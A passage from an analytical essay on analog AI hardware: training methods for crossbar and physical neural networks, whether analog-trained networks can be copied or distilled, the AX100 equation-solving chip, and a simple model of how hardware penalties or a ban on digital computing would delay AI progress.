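| Input 2, value 0.5 | +0.001 | −0.002 |

The errors come from the backward pass, so the machine must be able to run one and store every layer's inputs until the errors arrive. The weight changes are also tiny. If a cell's weight runs from −1 to 1 in 200 steps, each step is 0.01, and every change in the table is less than half a step.

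Precision matters most when the machine adds up the weight changes from many examples, because most of them cancel. For example, Wu and colleagues note that +10.0 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, so an error of 1% in the first number would be as large as the answer. They tested the effect of low precision by training a small language model digitally and rounding different quantities to 8 bits. Rounding the weights or the layers' outputs did almost no harm, but rounding the gradients (the calculated errors and weight changes) badly damaged training. Inference doesn't use gradients, which helps explain why it tolerates so much more noise.

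### How uneven steps bias the weights

A crossbar can update all its weights at once, as Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*. The chip sends pulses along the rows in proportion to the inputs and along the columns in proportion to the errors, and a cell's conductance changes when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide there. In principle, a large crossbar takes no longer to update than a small one.

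In most memory materials, an upward pulse and a downward pulse change the conductance by different amounts. For example, an upward pulse might add 0.01 × (1 − w) to the weight w, while a downward pulse subtracts 0.01 × (1 + w). The steps are equal at w = 0, but at w = 0.5 an upward pulse adds 0.005 and a downward pulse subtracts 0.015, so a pair that should cancel lowers the weight by about 0.01.

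Suppose that 0.5 is the correct weight. Once the cell reaches it, the training examples call for equal numbers of upward and downward pulses, and the uneven steps pull the weight back towards zero. It stops falling only when there are enough extra upward pulses to compensate. If p is the share of pulses that are upward, that happens when

p(1 − w) = (1 − p)(1 + w), or w = 2p − 1.

If p starts at 50% and rises by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 that the weight falls short, the weight settles at 0.25, half its correct value. Further training doesn't help, because the upward and downward changes already cancel out on average. Lee and colleagues describe the same effect in real devices, whose conductance settles between the target and the symmetry point, where upward and downward steps are the same size.

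Better materials could make conductance steps more even. *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes cells that change conductance almost evenly across hundreds of levels, though the network trained in hardware had only nine weights. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) simulates a molecular device with even steps and over 16,000 levels. A network of 640 such cells learned to recognise shrunken images of handwritten digits with 95.3% accuracy, compared with about 96.1% for the digital version. Uneven steps may therefore be a limit of today's devices rather than of analog memory in general.

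### The Tiki-Taka algorithms

The Tiki-Taka family of algorithms makes training work on cells with uneven steps by using two arrays. One holds the weights and does the forward and backward passes, while an auxiliary array collects the updates and periodically transfers them to the first. In the auxiliary array, each cell's symmetry point represents zero, so the pull towards that point only makes old updates fade and doesn't distort the weights.

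According to Lee and colleagues, the original algorithm needed cells with about 1,000 distinguishable levels. Its successor works with only tens of levels, because it adds up the transfers in an intermediate store and sends a pulse to the weights only when the total passes a threshold. But it still needs an accurate record of each cell's symmetry point. If the record is wrong, every reading of the auxiliary array includes a false update.

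*Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement with two further versions. One periodically reverses the sign of the updates going into the auxiliary array, then reverses the sign again when reading them out. If the true update is g and the false update is o, the array gives g + o in normal operation and −g + o when reversed. Reversing the second reading gives g − o, and adding this to the first gives 2g, so the false update cancels. The other version, AGAD, also measures each cell against a running average of its own recent values, which lets it learn quickly even when the recorded symmetry point is far off.

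Simulations suggest that the Tiki-Taka algorithms can train small networks about as well on flawed cells as on ideal ones. The largest network that Rasch and colleagues trained entirely in simulated analog arrays had 4.3 million weights. In 2025, a team that included three of those researchers used one of these algorithms on an image network with 26.6 million weights. But Wu and colleagues point out that this network had already learned from images on a digital computer, and that the simulated analog training only taught it to distinguish two or five new categories.

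Lee and colleagues were the first to run AGAD on physical hardware, in a study published in September 2026. Their array converged on a set of target weights with little error. This shows that the update mechanism works in real cells, but they have not yet trained a large network with it. Their design also needs four transistors per cell, making each cell about four times as large as usual.

### Adding up the weight changes digitally

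Wu and colleagues use analog arrays for the multiplications in the forward and backward passes but calculate the weight changes digitally. A digital buffer adds up changes that are too small to apply to a cell individually. If a cell moves in steps of 0.01 and its weight should rise by 0.002 per update, the chip sends it a pulse every fifth update. The chip doesn't check the pulse's effect, because the next forward pass uses the cell's actual weight and later updates can correct any error.

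The approach builds on *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, a 2020 study that trained about 199,000 weights in hardware to recognise handwritten digits. The older method failed when applied unchanged to language models. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed near 10.8, about the same as the loss from treating all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely. Wu and colleagues fixed this by matching the converters' ranges to the signals, spreading the starting weights across more of each cell's range, and using a modern training algorithm.

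They then simulated training for language models with 6.8 million to 123.6 million weights, based on measurements of electrochemical memory cells. The loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231, where N is the number of weights, compared with N^−0.238 for digital training. The analog models therefore improved with size almost as fast as the digital ones, but they were worse at every size. The study gives these losses for three of its models:

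| Model | Analog loss | Digital loss | Analog excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6.61 | 6.35 | 4% |
| Small | 5.62 | 5.30 | 6% |
| Medium | 4.87 | 4.55 | 7% |

By the analog formula, making up a 7% difference would take about 34% more weights. Training text grew along with the models, so it would also increase by about 34%, raising compute to about 1.8 times as much. A penalty of that size would be a modest one-time setback. But the gap widened from the smallest model to the largest, and Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments only once at each size, so the penalty for a trillion-weight model could be quite different.

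The simulation also doesn't show that analog training would save energy. The simulated arrays had 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters, and Wu and colleagues didn't estimate how much energy these would use. Calculating the weight changes takes about a third of the multiplications in training. If energy use were proportional to the number of multiplications, doing that third digitally would limit the saving to a factor of three, even if the analog part used no energy.

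### A physical forward pass with a digital backward pass

In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), Wright, Onodera and colleagues trained physical systems that weren't built to multiply by tables of weights. Their method, physics-aware training, runs the forward pass on the real system and the backward pass on a digital model of it.

Physics-aware training can work even when its model of the hardware is fairly inaccurate. Suppose the output should be 1.05, but the model predicts 1.00 and the real system gives 1.10. Training on the model alone would push the output up, which is the wrong way. Physics-aware training starts from the measured 1.10, so it pushes the output down. It uses the model only to estimate how each setting affects the result, and that estimate only has to point in roughly the right direction.

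Wright and colleagues demonstrated the method on optical, mechanical and electronic systems. Momeni and colleagues mention a later optical system with 10,000 adjustable parameters, which is still tiny. A large system would need a large digital model, and building one gets harder as the physics gets more complicated. A ban on digital computers would make the method unusable.

### Equilibrium propagation

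Some physical systems settle into a state of minimum energy, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Equilibrium propagation uses this tendency for both inference and training. The machine holds the inputs fixed and lets the circuit settle, which produces an output. It then nudges the output towards the right answer and lets the circuit settle again. Each weight changes according to how its own part of the circuit differs between the two states.

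In a network of resistors, the change in a resistor's conductance is

ΔG = k × (V₁² − V₂²),

where V₁ is the voltage across it before the nudge, V₂ is the voltage after, and k is a small constant. If the nudge lowers the voltage from 0.30 V to 0.28 V, the conductance goes up. A higher conductance tends to bring the voltages at the two ends closer together, so next time the circuit settles nearer the right answer without a nudge.

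This is close to what Hinton wanted from mortal computation, because the circuit's quirks affect both states and nobody has to measure them. Momeni and colleagues cite an estimate that training through physical processes of this kind could use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. In practice, it is hard to compare two states that don't exist at the same time. Two of the main experiments kept the first state in external memory, which loses much of the energy saving, while other prototypes use two coupled copies of the circuit.

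The largest physical example in Wu and colleagues' list has 8,200 weights and recognises words in Braille. Researchers have gone further in simulation, training image networks on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Nobody has shown that the method can train a large language model.

### Training without a model of the hardware

The simplest way to train a machine that nobody can describe is to change one weight slightly, see whether the output improves, and repeat for every weight. With a billion weights, a single update would take a billion trials, or about 17 minutes at a microsecond each. Changing all the weights at once in random directions takes far fewer trials per update, but gives a much noisier estimate of each weight's effect. Momeni and colleagues therefore list training time as growing in proportion to the number of weights for both methods.

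Local learning methods, such as Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, give each layer its own goal, so no error has to travel back through the network. Momeni's group has tested a related method on systems that calculate with sound, microwaves and light, without detailed knowledge of the physics in each layer. The review still calls it "far from clear" that local learning can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

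Another compromise, feedback alignment, sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead of the network's real ones. The network can still learn because its own weights gradually adapt to the random ones. But it is less accurate, especially if it is a convolutional network (a common type for images) or a recurrent one, which feeds its outputs back in as inputs.

### The AX100 and one-step equation solving

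In November 2026, the Chinese company Anatrix announced the AX100, an analog chip for a different part of training. It solves a matrix equation (a set of simultaneous equations) in one step. Global Times reports that a solution took under 100 nanoseconds in tests, and IT之家's *世界首颗：单次矩阵方程求解时间小于 100 纳秒，国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* adds that the chip used about 80 milliwatts. That works out to at most about 8 billionths of a joule per solution.

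Such a circuit runs a crossbar's calculation in reverse. In the earlier two-by-two example, inputs of 0.1 V and 0.2 V produced currents of 0.7 mA and 1.0 mA. The solver starts from those currents, and its amplifiers adjust the voltages until the crossbar delivers them. The circuit settles at 0.1 V and 0.2 V, which are the solution.

Solving equations can help training because ordinary training is slow when the error is much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Suppose two weights are at distances a and b from their best values, and the error is 50a² + ½b². If both distances start at 1, the slopes are 100 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight reaches its best value in one step, but the second moves 1% of the way and needs about 460 steps to get within 0.01 of its best value. Any learning rate above 0.02 would make the first weight overshoot its best value by more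 with each step.

A second-order method also uses the curvature of the error, or how fast each slope changes. Here the curvatures are 100 and 1, and dividing the slopes by them takes both weights to their best values in one step. In a real network, changing one weight affects the best values of the others, so the division becomes a matrix equation:

curvature matrix × weight changes = −slopes.

The full curvature matrix for a network with 2.72 million weights would have 7.4 trillion entries. Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, call the exact calculation impractical for large models, but their approximation trained image networks several times faster than a carefully tuned ordinary method. *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2018) explains the general approach,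 which treats each layer separately and replaces its matrix with two much smaller ones. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, two matrices with 4,096 rows each would replace one with almost 17 million rows.

Inverting even these smaller matrices takes a lot of computation, because the work grows with the cube of a matrix's size. Developers can split them into blocks, but *RePAST* (2022), a design for inverting matrices in resistive memory, estimates that small blocks could slow the progress of training by 29.4%. A chip that solved large equations efficiently could make second-order methods more attractive.

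Anatrix says its second-order method reduced the resources needed to update the parameters by 92% for one model and 56% for another. According to IT之家, the models were an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) with 2.93 million parameters and a transformer with 2.72 million. Neither news report gives the baseline for these reductions. If it was ordinary training, some of the reduction may come from the second-order method, which a GPU can also run, rather than from the chip.

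The figures also cover only the update step. If updates made up 20% of the total cost of training, a 92% cut would reduce the total by about 18%. The forward and backward passes would still need other hardware. The curvature changes as the network learns, so the chip would have to keep rewriting its cells. The reports don't say whether the 100 nanoseconds include this rewriting, or how large the equations were.

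The chip comes from a paper that Sun Zhong's team at Peking University published in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. According to IT之家, the team improved the precision of analog equation solving from about one part in a hundred to one part in ten million. Solvers can gain precision by finding a rough answer, calculating how far off it is, and solving again for the correction. If each solution is accurate to 1%, four rounds reduce the error to one part in 100 million, so a precise answer may take several rounds.

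Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* describes tests on wireless signal processing, in which the earlier chip matched digital accuracy with about one-hundredth of the energy. The AX100 is a commercial chip that followed quickly from this laboratory research. But no independent evidence yet shows that it makes training cheaper overall, and no one has used it to train a large model.

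### How much of Hinton's premise holds

Hinton claims that backpropagation works much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware, and he is right at today's scale. Momeni and colleagues say that an ideal analog method would need no mathematical model of the hardware, would save time and energy compared with digital training, and would cope with noise, drift and differences between machines. They judge that no known method perfectly meets any of these requirements.

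His explanation, that unknown quirks rule out an accurate backward pass, is weaker, at least for crossbars. A crossbar can do most of the backward pass with the same cells it uses for the forward pass, by applying the errors to the columns as voltages and reading the currents from the rows. A cell that conducts 10% too strongly does so in both directions, so the backward pass uses its real weight. The converters add errors that differ between the two passes, but Wu and colleagues included those in their simulation and training still worked.

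Adding up the weight changes precisely may be a more lasting obstacle, because analog precision takes so many resources. Doing that step digitally has scaled furthest, but Rasch and colleagues object that it limits the possible gain in speed. A strict analog-only rule would also forbid it. Developers would then depend on methods such as equilibrium propagation, whose performance at large scale is unknown.

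Progress has been slow. In Wu and colleagues' list, the record for physical hardware hasn't been broken since 2018, and the record in simulation rose less than fourfold between 2020 and 2026, from 34 million weights to 124 million. This could mean that the problem is very hard, or only that few people have worked on it. An analog-only law would lead more people to work on it.

### Analog chips for inference only

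For now, the practical use of analog chips is to run models trained on digital computers. If a rule required analog chips for inference but allowed digital training, developers could keep making more capable models, as long as the analog chips could run them. A ban on digital training would be much more restrictive because, although existing models could still run on analog chips, new ones would have to be trained on analog hardware. Even if real hardware matched the best simulation of analog training, it would produce a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019.

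Inference contributes somewhat to capability. A model can often solve harder problems with more computation per answer. In reinforcement learning, a model also generates many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Analog chips could generate the attempts cheaply, which would speed up this training, but digital machines would still have to calculate the new weights.

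## Can a trained analog network be copied?

Hinton's argument that analog hardware would hold AI back assumes that nobody can copy a network trained on it. That is true of some analog networks, but not of the ones on today's commercial chips. It depends on where the network learns and whether engineers can read its weights:

| Design | Where the network learns | What is left if the chip breaks |
|---|---|---|
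| Digital original | On a digital computer, which then sends the weights to the chip | The original file |
| Readable | On the chip, whose weights engineers can read | Whatever they have read out |
| Mortal | On the chip, whose weights nobody can read, or whose weights work only with quirks that nobody has modelled | Only what it has taught other machines |

Only mortal networks are uncopyable in Hinton's sense.

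### Which design existing chips follow

Inference chips such as IBM's and Mythic's run copies of networks that are also stored digitally. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* describes the simplest method, in which engineers write the trained weights to the chip's memory cells without retraining. Ulmann and colleagues point out that this rarely works well because each chip's cells deviate from their targets in different ways, so the network needs at least some fine-tuning on the chip that will run it. They call this mortal computation too, using the term more broadly than Hinton does. If such a chip breaks, the developer loses the fine-tuning but still has the original network.

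*Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose network can be copied at any point during training, because its digital unit keeps a precise copy of every weight. Like the mixed designs described earlier, the system also calculates the weight changes digitally. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for ordinary software training.

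Other experiments train only the last part of a network in analog hardware. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026), a digitally trained network processes photographs of bears, and a small analog array learns on the chip to tell the species apart. Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues (2025) studied a similar arrangement in *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning*, converting a digital model to analog and training a new final part. Most of a network like this exists as an ordinary file that can be copied, so a second chip would have to relearn only the last part.

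Truly mortal networks, which can't be copied to other hardware, exist only in laboratory experiments. *Evolution in Materio* describes a liquid-crystal device used to distinguish a 100-hertz signal from a 5,000-hertz one. The researchers found working settings by evolution, repeatedly varying the settings and keeping the best. When they saved successful settings and loaded them back into the same device, it no longer worked. Two or three more generations of evolution restored it. The saved settings had presumably left out something about the state of the material, so this network couldn't be copied reliably even onto its own hardware.

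### How copying errors build up

An analog copy is never exact, but whether the errors grow depends on what engineers copy from. Suppose that every write adds an independent random error of 3% of a weight's size. If each chip gets its weights from a stored digital master, each has an error of about 3%, however many chips there are. If each chip instead gets its weights from the previous chip, the errors add up. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of copies. After ten copies it is

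3% × √10 ≈ 9.5%.

| Number of copies | Latest copy, from a digital master | Latest copy, from the previous chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |

The 3% is an assumption, and the phase-change chip described earlier had errors of about 10% in some weights. Under Feng, Ye and colleagues' provisional noise limits, Llama 3 could tolerate the 3% error of a first copy but no more, while the diffusion model LLaDA could tolerate a chain of nine copies. *Lock-in EP* (2026) tested ways to repair networks with distorted weights and found that a network essentially had to be retrained once the noise overwhelmed what it had learned.

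Engineers could easily stop the build-up, though, by reading the original chip into a digital file once and making all later copies from that file. Noise in the readings wouldn't matter much, because it averages out over repeated readings. Even without the original, they could read ten chips written from the same master and average the results, which would reduce a 3% error to about 0.95%. A rule meant to make analog copies degrade would therefore have to ban storing the weights digitally, as well as calculating with them digitally.

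### What happens when a network moves

Random write errors make copying harder, and so does a network's adaptation to the fixed errors of the chip it learned on. This adaptation makes the network less accurate on other chips. In the earlier example, machine A's learned setting gave 0.73 on machine B instead of 1.00, while a setting not adapted to either machine would have given 0.80.

Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, worked out the general rule for small errors. Let L be the average squared error on a new chip without any adaptation, and let f be the share of it that adaptation can remove. Then

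error on the chip's own network = (1 − f) × L,
error after moving to another chip = (1 + f) × L.

If adaptation is perfect, f is 1, the error on the original chip is zero, and the error on other chips is twice what it would be without adaptation. Simulations of chips that calculate with pairs of photons matched the rule closely when the chips differed moderately, and less well when they differed a lot.

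Several experiments have measured the loss when a network moves, and how much of it training can prevent or repair:

- Wright and colleagues trained a vowel recogniser in simulation and moved it to an optical device.
- Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, moved a digit recogniser from software, where it scored 98%, to a real photonic chip. They also simulated moving one from the device it had adapted to, where it scored 92.3%, to others with different manufacturing errors.
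- *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) simulated moving a digit recogniser with 1,796 adjustable settings from software to a flawed chip.
- *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) used BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip that had learned a simple version of the video game Pong. Instead of changing chips, the researchers shuffled the neurons, so that the learned weights fed into the wrong ones.

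| Experiment | After the move | With relearning or better training |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, simulation to device | Near chance | 93%, trained with the device |
| Digits, software to real chip | 80% | 97%, trained to tolerate changes |
| Digits, device to other devices | 58.6% | 95.2%, trained to tolerate changes |
| Digits, software to simulated chip | 83.5% | 95.5%, relearning |
| Pong, neurons shuffled | Reward of 0.37 | Reward of 0.67, relearning |

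The amount of relearning varied. The simulated digit recogniser was back to 94.0% after 110 training steps. The Pong player, which originally earned a reward of 0.73, relearned for 50,000 steps, as many as it had taken to learn the game. It had kept some of its skill, since random play earns only about 0.1, but the experiment doesn't show whether the old weights saved any time.

BrainScaleS-2 also benefited from a hardware flaw. Random variation in its neurons led it to try different moves. A noise-free software simulation of the same network never learned, but it learned after the researchers added artificial noise. A network can therefore depend on a property of its hardware that is easy to reproduce on another machine.

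Developers can also prepare a network in advance to run on other devices. Xu and colleagues looked for settings where small changes hardly affect the result. Bashir and colleagues trained one group of settings on many simulated chips, each with different random errors. In a test involving a standard quantum logic gate, the average error on new chips was 0.027, compared with 0.191 for settings trained on a single chip.

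Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly (2022), in *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware*, instead trained networks on a model of the worst chip that a factory might produce. A photonic component with larger errors can perform fewer operations, but a better one can exactly perform all of those operations once engineers adjust its settings. In simulation, a network trained this way moved to other chips with no further loss of accuracy, even when their errors were up to five times today's. Training within the worst chip's limits reduced accuracy on one of the three image tests.

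Wu, Wang and colleagues found that training on a chip made networks easier to move to other chips. In their simulations, two image networks lost almost no accuracy on new chips and another lost less than 2%, while software-trained networks lost much more. The result probably differs from Xu's because the simulated chips differed only in random write errors. Training had exposed the networks to such errors throughout, so they learned to tolerate them, whereas Xu's devices had fixed errors, so a network could adapt to those of the device it trained on.

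All these networks are tiny by current standards, and the largest, with about 22 million memory cells, existed only in simulation. No large language model has been trained on an analog chip, so nobody has tried copying one. Still, when the first copy of a smaller network was poor, a little preparation or relearning often recovered most of the accuracy.

### Reading a network from its hardware

If a chip has no circuit for reading its weights, engineers can still measure them by applying a voltage to one row of a crossbar at a time and recording the current from every column. For a 4,096-by-4,096 crossbar, this takes 4,096 measurements, or about 4 milliseconds at a microsecond each. Repeating each measurement 100 times to average out the noise would take 0.4 seconds. The results show what each cell actually does, including its errors, so engineers could set another chip's cells to match.

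This method works only if the people copying the network can reach each layer's inputs and outputs. Chips that mix analog and digital parts usually allow this, because they have converters between the layers. A fully analog chip might not, although its designers could add a few connections to allow it at little cost.

Quirks that depend on one another would be much harder to measure. The table has almost 17 million cells, which form about 140 trillion pairs. If every pair interacted in its own way, testing them one at a time would take four and a half years, and larger groups of cells might interact too. Hinton's argument is strongest for hardware like this. Ordinary crossbars are very different, because their designers try to keep the cells independent.

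The gears to ascension, who proposed scanning the chip and then retraining the copy, thinks Hinton ruled out only an exact copy of a network, not a machine that behaves the same way. The transfer experiments support part of this, since networks that started from imperfect weights recovered much of their performance by relearning, but none of the experiments tested a physical scan.

### Teaching by distillation

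Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. Hinton helped develop it, and *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) explains that until then researchers generally thought a network's knowledge was inseparable from the memory that held it. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu et al., 2026) treats distillation as a way to steal a model, because it can reproduce the model's behavior without revealing its weights or design.

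Hinton compares this process to human teaching, which conveys about 100 bits per sentence, but a machine can pass on much more. A person identifying a wolf says one word, while a network can output a probability for each animal, such as 70% for wolf, 29% for dog and almost zero for goat, so the student also learns which animals look alike.

A language model produces a list like this for every token. With GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and 16 bits per probability, the list takes

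50,000 × 16 = 800,000 bits,

or as much as 8,000 sentences. Most of the probabilities are close to zero and tell the student little, so the useful information is much smaller. But even a list of only the 100 likeliest tokens, with 32 bits for each token and its probability, would take 3,200 bits, as much as 32 sentences.

Büchel and colleagues' experiments suggest roughly how long the teaching might take. Their students' results levelled off after 20 billion tokens of text. At 10,000 tokens per second, a teacher would process that much in 23 days. However, their students began with a copy of the teacher's weights and only had to learn to tolerate noise. A student that started without that copy would probably need far more text. It would also need a way to learn on analog hardware, and nobody has yet made one work for large models.

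Distillation is also a poor way to pool what different machines have learned. A delay of several weeks might be acceptable when replacing an old machine, but digital copies combine what they have learned at every training step. Mortal machines could do this only occasionally, and each would have to learn from the others without losing what it had already learned. Fast distillation therefore weakens Hinton's claim that knowledge is lost with the hardware more than his claim that digital copies learn faster together.

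### Could a rule require mortal hardware?

To prevent trained networks from being copied to new hardware, a government could ban digital training and digital storage of weights, and require chips with no circuits for reading individual cells. These measures would make copying harder but not impossible.

Whether a quirk is unmodelled depends on what engineers know, so a chip could meet the rule when it went on sale and become copyable a year later because someone had found a better way to measure its quirks. More consistent manufacturing would also make chips copyable, so the rule might have to require chips to differ from one another.

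The rule might also have to restrict training methods that make networks easier to move between chips. A network that can tolerate differences between chips can often tolerate changes in its surroundings too. Xu and colleagues measured their photonic chip at 22°C, then ran it at a room temperature of 20°C. The ordinary network's accuracy was 52%, while the network trained to tolerate changes scored 91%. Banning such training would make analog AI less reliable, even for people who never wanted to copy it.

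No rule could stop distillation completely, because a useful machine has to produce outputs. A regulator could require language models to reveal only the token they choose, not the probabilities. With 50,000 possible tokens, each choice carries at most about 16 bits, compared with 800,000 for the full list of probabilities. That would slow a student network considerably, but it could still learn from a large amount of text, and the text would be easy to copy.

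### What developers would lose

If mortal hardware did work as intended, developers couldn't back up their networks. If a chip broke, its network would be lost, and a developer couldn't go back to an earlier version after a bad update. The closest substitute would be training a second machine alongside each one, which would roughly double the hardware and still produce only an approximate copy.

They also couldn't sell identical products. Consistent results are already hard to get from analog chips whose weights are copied from the same digital original. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) simulated a few thousand transfers of a network's weights to analog hardware. With ordinary training, only 18.5% of the test items gave the right result on at least 95% of the copies. Hardware-aware training raised this to 79.5%. Mortal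 machines would probably differ more, because each would have to be trained separately. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists the need for physical access to every device and slow training on some chips among the practical limits of this kind of training.

nicky, who commented on the gears to ascension's post, called a mortal computer a "one-off, opaque black-box that may or may not do what you want". This is a problem for safety as well as for sales. Researchers can test one copy of a digital model, and the results apply to every copy with the same weights and settings. With mortal machines, they would have to test a sample and estimate the rest. If they tested 300 machines and found no dangerous behaviour, up to about 1% of all the machines could still be dangerous, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Among a million machines, that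 would be 10,000.

Researchers would also find it harder to investigate faults, because a mortal machine might change between runs and nobody could look inside it to find the weights responsible. They couldn't send a fix to every machine as an update, so they would have to retrain each one separately and check that the training had worked.

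## How much would a hardware limit slow AI progress?

Even a very large loss of hardware performance might delay AI by only a few years, because developers' compute and the efficiency of their algorithms have both been growing several-fold a year. The delay would be much longer if algorithms stopped improving without new hardware, and researchers disagree about whether that would happen.

### A simple model of delay

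Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If developers get twice as much compute and need only half as much for the same result, they have four times the effective compute. If physical compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of g = c × a each year.

Suppose a rule makes all AI hardware P times less useful, after which everything grows at its old pace. In t years, growth makes up a factor of gᵗ, so developers are back where they started when gᵗ = P. The delay in years is therefore

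t = ln P ÷ ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For algorithms, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, have a central estimate of sixfold. If compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, g is 30, and a 1,000-fold penalty costs

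ln 1,000 ÷ ln 30 = 6.91 ÷ 3.40 ≈ 2.0 years.

If the rule also froze compute after the penalty, only algorithms would improve. Making up the loss would take 6.91 ÷ ln 6, or 3.9 years, and developers would keep falling further behind their old path after that. A freeze without any penalty would slow progress to ln 6 ÷ ln 30, or about 53%, of its former rate. After five years, developers would be 2.4 years behind.

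The formula also works for better hardware. Chips 100 times as good as today's would bring progress forward by ln 100 ÷ ln 30, or about 1.4 years. The results change if algorithms improve only threefold a year:

| Change in hardware | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold penalty, compute keeps growing | 2.0 years' delay | 2.6 years' delay |
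| 1,000-fold penalty, then a freeze | 3.9 years to make up the loss | 6.3 years to make up the loss |
| Freeze alone | 53% of the former rate | 41% of the former rate |
| Hardware 100 times better | 1.4 years sooner | 1.7 years sooner |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how large P would be for training a large model on analog hardware, and the growth rates could change. But under the formula, the delay grows much more slowly than the penalty. With g at 30, each further factor of ten in the penalty adds only about eight months, so a million-fold penalty would delay progress by about four years if compute kept growing.

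The effects of analog hardware estimated earlier look small under the same formula. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, analog training needed about 1.8 times as much compute as digital training, which would delay progress by two months. The 3.3-fold energy saving in the earlier example would bring progress forward by about four months, even if electricity were the only limit and developers used all the saved energy for more computation.

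Mortal hardware would slow AI more, because it would cause a setback and also lower the rate of progress. In the earlier example of 1,000 mortal machines, each network gets a thousandth of the compute. If each network must also fit on one machine of a fixed price, its compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar, which is at most about 1.4-fold a year by Sastry and colleagues' figures. Total growth would fall from 30-fold to about 8.5-fold a year, which is 63% of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, making up the 1,000-fold loss would take 3.2 years. Distillation between machines would reduce the slowdown by an unknown amount.

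### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing older and newer models that reach the same capability with different amounts of compute. Newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their capability.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit scaling laws that allowed for improvement over time. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, which other researchers usually round to three. The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. A co-author, writing in Epoch AI's *The least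 understood driver of AI progress*, calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

The sixfold estimate comes from more recent models. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then described each model's capability as

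capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Llama models. The members of each family share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which was worth as much as multiplying compute by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

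The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, and better algorithms alone would account for about 0.3 of that. In the delay model, progress therefore continues at about half its former rate after a freeze. Forethought, a research organisation, assumes a similar split in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, with half of recent progress coming from compute and half from software.

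The uncertainty is very large, though. The three Llama families give different values of k, which imply a yearly gain anywhere from 1-fold to 50-fold. Progress at fixed compute could be between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, so a freeze might slow progress to between a fifth and nine-tenths of its previous rate.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures something slightly different. It tracks how quickly the least training compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on a widely used capability index fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of these trends gave a 60-fold reduction a year and the median gave 16-fold, with individual scores ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, but still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek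 model to fall about 13-fold over the following year. The paper's overall estimate was a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier. Once a leading model exists, other developers know its capabilities are possible and can distil it into smaller models. The 60-fold figure therefore helps predict how soon a small group could match today's best model, but it would be misleading in the delay model, which is about the frontier.

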